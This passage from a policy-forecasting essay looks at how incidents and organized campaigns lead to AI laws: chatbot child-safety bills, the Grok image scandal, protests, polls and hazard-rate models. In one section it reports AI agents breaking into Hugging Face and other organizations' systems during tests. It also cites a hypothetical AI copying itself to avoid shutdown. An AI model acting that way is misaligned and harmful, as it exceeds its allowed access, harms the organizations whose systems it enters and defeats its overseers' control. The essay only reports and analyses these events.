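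The House package then met opposition from the main sponsors of a related Senate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate bill would give online platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to children. The House package left out this duty, and the sponsors refused to accept anything without it. Senator Rand Paul objected to the duty because he thought platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid being sued. At the end of September he blocked an attempt to pass the Senate bill quickly, as Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate* reports.

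So an organized public can still fail to get a law passed, even with sympathetic victims, a unanimous committee vote and support from both parties. The child-safety groups did have some success in Washington in opposing a measure. In 2025 they joined state attorneys general and others against a ten-year freeze on enforcing state AI laws, which Republican leaders had put into a budget bill. The Senate removed the freeze that July. It would have threatened many of the state laws described here.

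Critics see the response as an overreaction. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, writes that every new technology sets off a "legislative reflex" to protect children, and warns against moral panic. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to Congress deciding how parents should supervise their children. Some of the laws may well be too broad. A rule against simulated friendship could also affect a harmless language tutor, depending on how regulators read it. Judging whether the response as a whole was disproportionate would require knowing how often chatbots contribute to serious harm and how often they help someone in distress, and neither rate can be estimated from a series of lawsuits.

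### AI agents in other organizations' systems

The agent incidents of 2026 led to many responses but far fewer laws. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking abilities. It later called this the most severe activity of its kind it had found from its models. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during badly configured tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth case.

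Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes agents targeting an Australian government website that holds health information, and mentions reports of attempts against two American agencies. The Australian case led to a hearing there. The table lists the main responses in the United States.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Who began it |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran |
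| July 28 | A letter from employees | AI company staff |
| August 18 | Announcement of a two-week pause in some training | OpenAI |
| August 31 | Announcement of a pause in some tests and training | Anthropic |
| September 3 | Bill on the security of AI agents | Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler |
| Early September | Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face breach | Senator Hawley |
| Late September | A wider pause in training | OpenAI |
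| September 29 | Voluntary White House accord | President Trump and six technology companies |
| September 30 | Confirmation of an inquiry into AI companies | The FTC |
| October 1 | AI Agent Accountability Act | Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy |
| November | AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Representatives from both parties |
| November | Four bills on AI and cybersecurity | House Republicans |
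| November 19 | Outline of a revised FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan |

The companies changed their behaviour fastest. OpenAI and Anthropic could stop some of their own work without anyone's approval, and they did so within weeks. A defender of the trigger view could fairly count this in its favour, because serious incidents led the companies to hold back without outside groups forcing them to. But the companies could also easily reverse these decisions, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on August 28, ten days after announcing its first pause.

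Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the agreement in court. Nuclear utilities responded similarly to Three Mile Island by setting up their own inspection body. That body became useful partly because government regulators backed it, and so far no federal regulator has that role for AI agents.

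The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do it. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill as introduced might not have applied to it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

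*Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) presents the September bill by Gottheimer and Lawler as another response to the Hugging Face incident. The Hawley and Murphy bill of October 1 would make people who build or run AI agents liable, in some cases criminally, for hacking by those agents. One of the four Republican bills would create an advisory board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, but the board would have no power to regulate. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the sponsor of another of the four cited a worldwide outage of Microsoft's Outlook email service. Legislators responded to the same summer's incidents with proposals as different as a shutdown power, criminal liability and an advisory board.

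In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill, the most promising effort in the Senate. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus*, relays a report that the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon largely prompted the negotiations. His explanation of the danger may have moved the senators more than the break-ins did, though the break-ins probably made his warning easier to believe.

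Apart from the employees, nobody in the table belongs to the public as strategy writers usually mean it. Outside groups may still have contributed, because campaigners often work on bills that carry only a legislator's name. The business group Leadership Now Project, for example, has proposed mandatory incident reports, liability rules and a power to halt dangerous models. But there was no equivalent of the parents. The direct victims were organizations such as Hugging Face, which have lawyers and could settle matters with an AI company privately. Agent security is still close to what May calls a policy without a public.

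Businesses that use agents are the group most likely to change that. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's new contract terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If Congress makes the users of agents liable as well, those customers will have a shared problem, a specific demand and trade associations to pursue it. They would probably ask for developers to bear more of the cost rather than for AI to be slowed down.

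Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a November exit poll in which 56% of respondents said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, we can't tell how many respondents had AI agents in mind. On the same day, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures, put forward by local campaigns, to restrict data centers. The new House caucus plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, which would at least shorten the time between the next incident and a proposal.

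### Laws that came before the agent incidents

Illinois adopted SB 315, an AI safety law, on July 6. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, and OpenAI disclosed its part in it on July 21. The law was therefore not a response to that agent incident, though both came in the same month.

California's SB 813 is a less obvious case because it was proposed more than a year before the incidents. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it early in 2025 to set up independent bodies that would check AI systems. According to CalMatters, Newsom signed two bills on standards for AI auditors in the week of September 10, 2026, and SB 813 was probably one of them. The incidents could still have affected his decision, since a governor may find it harder to veto an AI safety bill after a summer of bad news, but we can't know whether he would have signed it without them.

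Federal measures have similar histories. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for the most advanced AI, grew out of a draft published in June. Trahan's revised version would expand safety-incident reporting and preserve stricter state laws, so the summer's events and the November elections may have influenced its terms. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the FTC's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, though it looks like a response because officials confirmed it on September 30.

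Legislation on advanced AI had also passed without any comparable incident. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which covers developers of large AI models, before he signed the chatbot law that October (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). New York followed in December with its RAISE Act. In both states, researchers and advocacy groups had been arguing with much of the industry about such rules for some time. These laws fall under f(0) in the formula for the trigger view, which predicts no laws there.

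By early December 2026, the agent incidents had clearly caused inquiries, bills and temporary changes in company policy, but it is much harder to identify a statute that was passed because of them.

### Grok and the European ban

The case of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, supports the trigger view better. Around the start of 2026, users got Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. The images spread widely, and several governments opened investigations or restricted the service. X tightened its rules within weeks.

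The European Union was already amending its AI Act, which regulates AI according to how risky its uses are, when the scandal broke. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, mainly to delay and simplify parts of the Act. The European Parliament and the member governments added a ban on AI-made intimate images during negotiations the following spring. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amended law entered into force on July 27, with bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material applying from December 2.

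The ban followed the scandal very quickly by EU standards, and it dealt with exactly the harm that had made the news. The timing is unlikely to have been a coincidence, and a forecaster who expected a shocking misuse of AI to bring a matching prohibition would have been right.

That was easy, however, because the package was already moving through the legislature and the AI Act already had a list of forbidden practices to which negotiators could add an entry. It also helped that in 2024, after years of campaigning by women's organizations, the EU had adopted a directive that requires member states to make it a crime to share such images without consent. This looks a lot like Kingdon's policy window, with a familiar problem, a simple proposal and a bill about to pass. If the scandal had come a year later, the ban might have had to wait for the Commission to draft a new law.

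But the rest of the package postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, as industry groups had wanted. Public anger over one misuse of AI led legislators to ban that misuse, but it did not make them stricter about AI in general. If L is a single quantity, it is unclear whether the law that followed the Grok scandal raised or lowered it.

### Other explanations for the difference

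The chatbot and agent cases differ in at least five ways besides organization, and some of these explain more than others.

Visible victims probably matter a great deal. Legislators can picture a grieving parent much more easily than a compromised computer system, and the Grok case also had recognizable victims. But the effect of visibility is hard to separate from the effect of organization, because the parents supplied both. If they had grieved privately, fewer legislators would have known what happened.

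News reports and lawsuits have also linked chatbots to deaths and delusions among adults, but most of the strictest new rules protect only minors. Adults who come to harm have no organization comparable to Common Sense Media. At best, this comparison suggests that organized groups matter, because there is a simpler explanation, which is that people are more willing to restrict what children do.

The chatbot cases led to more law even though it was harder to establish in them that AI was at fault. A suicide can have many causes, and the companies dispute the families' accounts. OpenAI contends, for instance, that ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam Raine to crisis services. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself said that its agents were responsible. If legislators had mainly needed to know whether AI was at fault, they would probably have acted faster on the agents.

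Chatbot harms were easier to address than agent misbehavior, at least at first. Many states required companies to remind users that they are talking to a machine, perhaps because doing so costs almost nothing. Nobody has an equally simple rule that would keep a capable agent from misbehaving. But a duty to report incidents would also be fairly simple, and Congress hasn't passed one for agents. Stricter chatbot rules on audits and risk assessments took longer and met more opposition, so simplicity may explain the first laws better than the later ones.

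Nearly all the chatbot laws came from states, while most of the bills about agents are in Congress. The federal responses to the two subjects were much more alike. Congress held hearings or opened inquiries on both, and members introduced bills on both, but neither had led to a federal law by early December. Hacking, national security and the safety of unreleased models seem more like federal matters than children's products do. But Illinois, California and New York have all passed laws on AI safety, so states could respond to agents too.

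State legislatures have had little chance to pass laws on agents since the disclosures about Hugging Face. Most finish their regular sessions by June, before the disclosures, and only a few were still meeting in August. The lack of such laws is therefore weak evidence of what the legislatures will do.

The short time since OpenAI's disclosure weakens the comparison even at the federal level. Only about four and a half months passed between the disclosure and early December 2026. Garcia filed her suit in October 2024, and at the same point afterward, in March 2025, no state had passed a companion chatbot law. New York enacted the first about seven months after the suit, and California enacted its law almost a year after the suit.

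A rough calculation gives an idea of how little the absence of a law proves so far. Suppose the hazard rate for a first law on agents is constant, and that the average wait would be seven months, the same as for chatbots. The chance of no law after four and a half months is then

e^(−4.5/7),

or about 53%. If the lack of an organized public doubled the average wait to 14 months, the chance would be about 73%. Seeing no law is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely if organization matters that much as it is if it makes no difference. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that organization matters at about 58%.

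The calculation is crude, because one earlier case is a poor guide to the average and the hazard rate surely changed while legislatures were out of session. Accounting for the recess would weaken the evidence further. The differences within the chatbot case are more informative, because every state was responding to the same deaths, but the laws varied with the bills, groups and governors involved. The first reasonable comparison for agents will be possible when state legislatures and the new Congress meet in January 2027.

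## Forecasting when and how regulation arrives

A few months without a law on AI agents could provide little evidence for one guess over another about how long such a law takes. To test the trigger view, forecasters need to know where its predictions differ from those of a view that includes organized publics. Writing both views as hazard rates makes the differences easier to see. All the rates and probabilities in the model below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

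### Incidents and campaigns as rates

Suppose that serious AI incidents happen λ times a year on average, and that each one leads to a law with probability q. The hazard rate of a first law is then λq. If it stays constant, the chance of a law within t years is

1 − e^(−λqt).

If an incident happens every two years on average (λ = 0.5) and each has a one in five chance of leading to a law (q = 0.2), such laws arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year, and the chance of one within three years is 26%. This calculation follows the trigger view and uses the single number q to represent all the politics between an incident and a law.

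An organized public may win laws without an incident, at a rate h, and may also raise q by having a bill ready when an incident comes. The total rate becomes λq + h. If h is 0.15 and q rises to 0.4, the total is 0.35 a year, and the chance of a law within three years is 65%. The share of first laws that need no incident is h divided by the total, or 43%.

But companies organize too. If industry lobbying cuts h to 0.05 and q to 0.1, incidents and campaigns each contribute 0.05, and the total returns to 0.1, which is what it was without campaigns.

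| Illustrative case | λ | q | h | Total rate | Law within three years | First laws needing no incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents only | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 26% | 0% |
| Campaigns, little opposition | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 65% | 43% |
| Campaigns and industry lobbying | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 26% | 50% |

A forecaster who believed that only incidents matter could therefore give the same date as one who believed that campaigners and lobbyists cancel out each other's influence. The year the law passed would not show which of them was right. They would disagree, though, about how stable the forecast was. If the industry stopped resisting, the rate in the contested case would more than triple without any change in the number of accidents.

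The two cases give different forecasts for particular years. In a year without an incident, the chance of a law is zero if only incidents matter and about 5% in the contested case. After an incident, the chance is 20% if only incidents matter, while in the contested case the incident itself adds only 10%. Detecting a difference this small could take decades in one country, but the United States has fifty states. In the contested case, a year without an incident would bring between two and three first laws across the states on average, with a 92% chance of at least one. The 92% assumes that states decide independently, which they don't, since legislators copy one another's bills. Even so, a few laws in a year without an incident would be strong evidence that h is above zero.

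The terms λq and h overlap. Megan Garcia began campaigning because her son had died, so the law she helped to pass could belong to either term. The delay between an incident and a law may help to separate them. If attention halves every three months, as in the earlier calculation about policy windows, about 94% of the effect an incident has through attention alone comes within a year. A law that passes two years after an incident, with no new incident in between, probably resulted more from the campaign the incident started than from attention.

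### Timing, level, subject and duration

Checking whether laws come soon after incidents is a useful test only if the forecaster counts incidents above a threshold fixed in advance. When incidents are frequent, almost any law will come soon after one. If incidents occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in the past year is 1 − e^(−λ), which is 39% at one incident every two years and 98% at four a year. Someone who counted every worrying disclosure by an AI company in 2026 could find an incident shortly before nearly any law.

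The number of companion chatbot laws passed in 2027 will help test whether regulation slows when public attention fades. Twelve states passed such laws in the first half of 2026, about a quarter of those that had none. If the same share of the remaining states act in their next sessions, there should be about nine more. If the laws depended only on attention, and attention halved every three months, the rate a year later would be a sixteenth of what it was, and the most likely number of new laws would be zero. The real difference should be smaller, because new lawsuits may well renew the attention and the most willing states have probably already acted. But a forecaster who expects the subject to fade would still predict considerably fewer laws than one who expects campaigners to keep going.

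The views also differ on which governments act. A national incident alarms every state at once, so if q is 0.2, about ten of fifty states would respond, and none would pass a law in a year without an incident. Campaigns that won the same number of laws would spread them more evenly over time. The twelve chatbot laws do look bunched, but they would be bunched in any case because most legislatures finish their sessions by June.

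The trigger view suggests that action is most likely to come from the government with power over the danger, such as Congress in the case of AI agents that break into computers across borders. But campaigners go to whichever government will listen, which is why the data center moratoriums began with counties and towns. A forecast that covered only Congress would have missed most of the American AI laws passed in 2025 and 2026.

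The subject of a law is informative when it doesn't match the latest incident. The European ban on AI-made intimate images matched the Grok scandal exactly, as one would expect on the trigger view, whereas California's rule on firing by algorithm reflected what unions had wanted for years. Cases are harder to judge when a campaign's existing demand also fits the incident, as with SB 243 and the deaths of chatbot users. It then helps to know whether a bill already contained the main provisions before the incident.

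The last difference is how long a law survives. Attention can pass a law, but after it has gone somebody still has to defend the budget, sue when officials ignore the rules and turn up when the industry asks for changes. Suppose a government without a law passes one at a rate a, and a government with one repeals or guts it at a rate r. In the long run, the law is in force for a fraction of the time equal to

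a / (a + r).

If a is 0.1, a law with organized defenders and a repeal rate of 0.05 would be in force two thirds of the time, while a law without organized defenders and with a repeal rate of 0.2 would be in force one third of the time. Forecasters who agreed about when the first law would pass could still disagree by a factor of two about the probability of a law being in force in 2040.

Some laws, such as the Mann Act, outlast the alarm that produced them even without a movement to protect them, because repeal takes effort. The voluntary pauses of 2026 are the easiest to undo, since a company can end one whenever it likes. Moratoriums fall in between. They expire unless someone renews them, so their renewal or expiry is an early sign of whether the campaign behind them has lasted.

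### Laws that reach frontier AI and laws that raise its costs

Many people who forecast AI regulation care about it mainly because it might slow the development of the most capable models. They therefore care more about what AI laws cover than how many there are.

| Kind of law | Examples | Effect on frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training or release | Licences, a power to order a shutdown, a treaty banning superintelligence | Can stop it |
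| Duties on developers | Published safety plans, audits, incident reports | Makes it easier to see from outside |
| Rules on products | Time limits on children's chatbots, a human decision before a dismissal | Changes what companies can sell |
| Rules on inputs | Data center moratoriums, charges for power lines | Raises costs and delays computing power |

Organized groups have had most of their success with products and inputs. California's SB 53 and similar state laws apply to frontier developers, but SB 53 mainly requires them to report serious incidents and publish how they manage the gravest risks. It does not limit what they train. Binding limits on training are still proposals in the United States.

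A duty to report incidents could still affect later laws. It would reveal some failures that companies now keep to themselves, and so raise λ as the public experiences it. If campaigners won such a law in a year with few public incidents, it might then reveal the incidents that the trigger view relies on.

Higher costs would probably delay frontier development less than opponents of data centers might hope. In 2025 the technology writer Azeem Azhar estimated that new American tariffs could add 15–17% or more to the cost of a cutting-edge AI data center. The *AI 2027* team didn't dispute the figure, but pointed out that the computing power behind the largest AI grows about fourfold a year. They thought the tariffs might delay AGI by a few months at most. At fourfold annual growth, developers would make up for a 17% rise in cost in

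ln(1.17) / ln(4) = 0.11 years,

or about six weeks. Even a doubling of costs would take only six months to make up. Making data centers pay for their own power lines would have an effect of this kind.

The calculation assumes that investors will keep paying for fourfold growth whatever it costs. It also treats every obstacle as a fixed percentage increase in cost, but developers can't build under a moratorium however much they spend. A dozen scattered moratoriums might raise costs only slightly, since developers can go elsewhere, while a national one would lower the growth rate.

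### The Washington protest

Some strategy writers' forecasts of how the public will react to AI can already be partly checked. In *AI 2027*, people who fear losing their jobs to AI hold a 10,000-person protest in Washington in late 2026. With a few weeks of 2026 left, the marches against AI development for which reporters have given figures have been far smaller.

In March, nearly 200 people marched between AI companies' offices in San Francisco. The organizer, former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. About 400 people marched there on July 11, according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026). In October, activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide protest calling for a freeze on rapid AI development and for regulation by Congress, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

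In mid-November, Trazzi's movement held simultaneous rallies in about twenty cities. About 150 people came in San Francisco and about a hundred in Paris, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. The article gives no attendance for a similar demonstration in Washington, but that crowd was probably not far larger, since the article leads with the San Francisco figure.

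The forecast looks too high by a factor of about 25, even against the largest of these San Francisco marches. It is hard to score formally because *AI 2027* attaches no probability to the protest, and its authors never expected every detail of their most likely story to come true. A common score is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who had given the protest a 60% chance would score 0.36 if it didn't happen, where zero is a perfect score.

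The larger mistake was about the form opposition would take. In the scenario, a big march changes nothing. The actual marches were small, but campaigns against data centers changed the rules in hundreds of counties and towns. The scenario's account of the public includes no such campaigns. A forecaster who measured public influence by the size of marches would have concluded that the public had very little.

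The marches also didn't obviously grow after the summer's incidents. The July crowd of 400 gathered on the day the attack on Hugging Face began, before the public knew about it, and the November crowd in the same city was less than half as large. In London, more than 300 people marched in February, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports "hundreds" at a march in late November. The November rallies were spread over twenty cities, which may have made each crowd smaller, so the total could have risen, but these figures show no sign that people had been waiting for an accident before they would march.

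The organizers timed their November rally to fall a few days before President Trump and President Xi were due to meet at a summit in Shenzhen, where the two leaders could act on the group's demand for a treaty banning superintelligence. In July, the group had asked the heads of AI companies to promise a pause if all their competitors did the same. Organized groups often change their demands and targets in this way.

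Some bettors still expect much larger protests. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the question *We will see a 100k person anti-AI protest before 2030* stood at 48% in April 2025 and had risen to 74% by December. If the largest march doubled every year from 400 people, it would pass 10,000 in the fifth year and 100,000 in the eighth. But movements don't have to grow at a steady rate, and a large union or church that decided to march could bring more people in a day than campaigners for a pause have drawn in three years.

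### Gallup's four per cent

*AI 2027* forecast that 4% of Americans would name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027, partly because the poll's results are hard to move even on subjects that worry many people.

Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words. They can name more than one problem, so the results add up to about 133%. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone. AI has no category of its own, so answers about it presumably fall mostly under "Advancement of computers/technology". Fewer than 0.5% of respondents gave an answer in that category in July. In the table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the figure is 1% for both August and September.

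The change from July to August came after the disclosures about Hugging Face, but it is too small to mean much. One per cent of 1,200 people is twelve people, and rounding could make a difference of one or two answers look like a rise. The category had also reached 1% in April, before the incidents. Earlier results from Gallup (2026), which go back to late 2025, also move between 1% and less than 1%.

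Nobody can score the forecast until 2027 is over, but the team's view that the poll is hard to move looks right so far. In August and September 2026, 1% of Americans named technology, the same share as named the environment and climate change, which the team had used as its comparison. Far more named the government or poor leadership (30% in September) or the cost of living (13%).

Other forecasters expect a bigger rise. In July 2026, the 96 forecasters answering *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* on the forecasting site Metaculus put the figure for January 2028 at 11.7%. That is roughly three times the *AI 2027* team's number, which was for a slightly earlier period. Some participants argued for a lower number because all technology issues together had stayed below 0.5% despite three years of AI news.

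Regulation can arrive before Gallup's figure rises. A dozen states passed chatbot laws, and hundreds of local governments restricted data centers, while the figure was at 1% or less. A determined group can press legislators long before most people think of its issue first. Some of the people behind those measures would also not have appeared in Gallup's technology category. Someone angry about her electricity bill might say that the biggest problem is the cost of living, and someone who had lost work to AI might say jobs.

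The figure may be more useful for forecasting laws that need a national majority against strong resistance. If a limit on frontier AI ever comes to a vote in Congress, it will probably matter a great deal whether 1% or 20% of voters rank AI as their top issue.

### What forecasters would learn from a warning shot

The trigger view also requires an incident severe enough to change minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, examines this question for AI risk. It covers 22 people who disagreed about the danger. One group was made up of worried AI experts, and the other of sceptics, mainly superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

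The two groups worked together to find events before 2030 that would most change their estimates. One of the best was a finding by independent evaluators that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, which would raise the sceptics' estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. An escalating series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage would raise it only to 0.25%.

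On these numbers, a laboratory result that harmed nobody would have alarmed the sceptics more than incidents that killed 100,000 people, so alarm does not always increase with severity. By Bayes' rule, their answers imply that the evaluators' finding was about ten times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one, while the deadly incidents were only about two and a half times as likely. The sceptics may have thought that ordinary misuse could cause deaths on that scale. Or they may have had the $10 billion in mind, since a single bad cyberattack could cost that much without being much evidence of a risk of human extinction. There were only 22 participants, so each group's figures depend on a few people.

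The sceptics might also have expected governments to respond. An incident can give a forecaster reason to think AI is more dangerous while also prompting people to reduce the danger. The forecaster in the earlier example raised the probability that AI was seriously dangerous from 10% to 31% after a report that a model had lied. Suppose that dangerous AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe without regulation and a 20% chance with it, and that such an incident always brings regulation. The forecaster should then put the chance of catastrophe at 2.4% before the report and about 6% afterwards, even though the new law has halved the danger. Someone who asked only whether a warning shot would raise or lower the estimate could easily and wrongly conclude that the law had increased the danger.

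Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's larger surveys had the same disagreement about responses. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy to adapt. They disagreed about whether AI would ever kill a tenth of the world's population, partly because some expected warning events to lead to protective rules first.

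In Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), 22 forecasters gave a 69% chance that the policy response to such a disaster would be insufficient. The group is small, and people could disagree about what counts as sufficient. But if even a million deaths would probably not lead to adequate law, q is low for severe incidents too, and forecasters need to know what else could raise it.

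### Why binding limits may still need a shock

Even if all of this is true, the trigger view could still be right about the laws that matter most to AI safety writers. The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 won rules that cost AI companies fairly little or affected one building at a time. A limit on training frontier models would threaten the main business of some of the richest companies in the world, and governments that see AI as a contest with a rival would also resist it. Its benefits would be spread over everyone alive. For a law like that, h may be close to zero, which leaves only λq.

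History gives this reply some support. Campaigners and diplomats had worked for years to end nuclear testing before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Less than a year after the crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests. The crisis seems to have given the American and Soviet leaders a reason to reach an agreement that their negotiators could not. Bans on human cloning show that a prohibition doesn't always need a disaster, since many countries adopted them even though no one had cloned a person. But there was no large cloning industry to oppose the bans, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had itself been a kind of shock.

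Organization can greatly change the forecast even if nearly every law needs a shock. Suppose, again for illustration, that an incident bad enough to make a binding limit possible happens once in ten years on average (λ = 0.1), and that campaigns alone would win such a law at a rate of only 0.002 a year. If nobody has prepared and q is 0.1, the chance of a law within three years is about 4%. If advocates have a workable draft and allies in government, and q is 0.6, the chance is about 17%. In the prepared case, 97% of first laws would still follow a shock. The trigger view would be right about what set them off, but a forecaster who ignored preparation could misjudge the chance of a law by a factor of four.

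MIRI did some of this preparation in May 2026, when it published a draft international agreement on AI modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It is uncertain whether the draft would raise q by much, since it has no government sponsor. A shock would also have to come early enough to be useful, and if AI progresses as fast as *AI 2027* describes, there would be less than three years left.

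The reply is therefore a good reason to forecast binding limits separately from other AI laws. A long list of chatbot rules and data center moratoriums is weak evidence about whether Congress would restrict training. Nor does the lack of binding limits show that the public has had no influence.

### Wording questions that test both views

Poor wording can make a forecasting question useless even if everyone forecasts well. Bettors on the 100,000-person protest asked whether crowds in several cities would count together, whether to believe the organizers' estimate, and whether AI had to be the protest's main subject. The November rallies, held in twenty cities at once, show why the first point matters. Manifold's *Large anti-AI protest in a Western country by EOY2025?* was more carefully worded. It required at least 10,000 participants in one of the listed countries, opposition to AI as the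 main purpose, and credible news reports or official records as proof. It resolved to no.

The answer to a forecasting question can also depend on the source used to resolve it. Metaculus' *Will the Global Protest Tracker report any protests in the United States* (2025) asked whether the tracker would list any American protest with at least 10,000 people before July 1, 2025. Forecasters gave this a 75% chance, and the answer was no. Millions of Americans had joined the "No Kings" demonstrations on June 14, so the result presumably depended on how or when the tracker recorded them.

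Vague terms cause similar trouble. When 73 people had forecast on Metaculus' *When will concern about artificial intelligence go mainstream in the United States?* (2023), the median date was April 26, 2026. By that date, 46% of voters viewed AI negatively, yet only about 1% of Americans named technology as the country's main problem. Concern could count as mainstream by the first measure but not the second. "Insufficient", "backlash" and "meaningful regulation" are also ambiguous unless the question includes exact criteria for them.

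A forecasting question about a law should name the government, the deadline and what the law must do at minimum. For example, a forecaster could ask, "Between January 1 and December 31, 2027, will any US state enact a statute that requires a developer to get government approval before training or releasing an AI model?" The question should also specify whether a governor's order counts, and whether a law counts if it has passed but is not yet in force.

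To test the trigger view, forecasters should answer this question twice. They should first assume that, in the twelve months before the law passes, an AI system killed at least ten people or caused at least $1 billion in damage, according to an official investigation. They should then assume that no such incident occurred. Only one of these forecasts can be scored for any given law or year, but the gap between them shows how much the forecaster thinks incidents affect the chance of a law passing. Someone who holds the trigger view strictly should put the second forecast near zero.

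A few questions of other kinds would separate the views on subject and duration.

| Question | If the public only reacts | If organized groups matter |
|---|---|---|
| How many states will pass their first companion chatbot law in the first half of 2027, if no new death makes national news? | None or very few | Several |
| Of the first five state AI laws after the next severe incident, how many will have a sponsor who had introduced a similar bill before it? | Few | Most |
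| Will New York have a data center moratorium, or a law with permanent conditions in its place, in force on January 1, 2028? | Probably not | Probably |

Questions are less useful for this purpose when both sides expect the same answer, even if the subject is important. Almost everyone would bet against a federal limit on training in a year without an incident, so another year with neither would hardly change anyone's mind about the public.

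One result will seldom settle much either. Suppose a supporter of the trigger view gives a law in a quiet year a 5% chance and a critic gives it 30%. If no law passes, the supporter scores 0.0025 and the critic 0.09, so the supporter wins narrowly. If one does, they score about 0.90 and 0.49, and the critic wins by much more. Over many states and several years, the averages would favour whoever gave the better probabilities. They should agree on the list of qualifying incidents before the first year, because once a law has passed, someone can nearly always find an incident that came before it.
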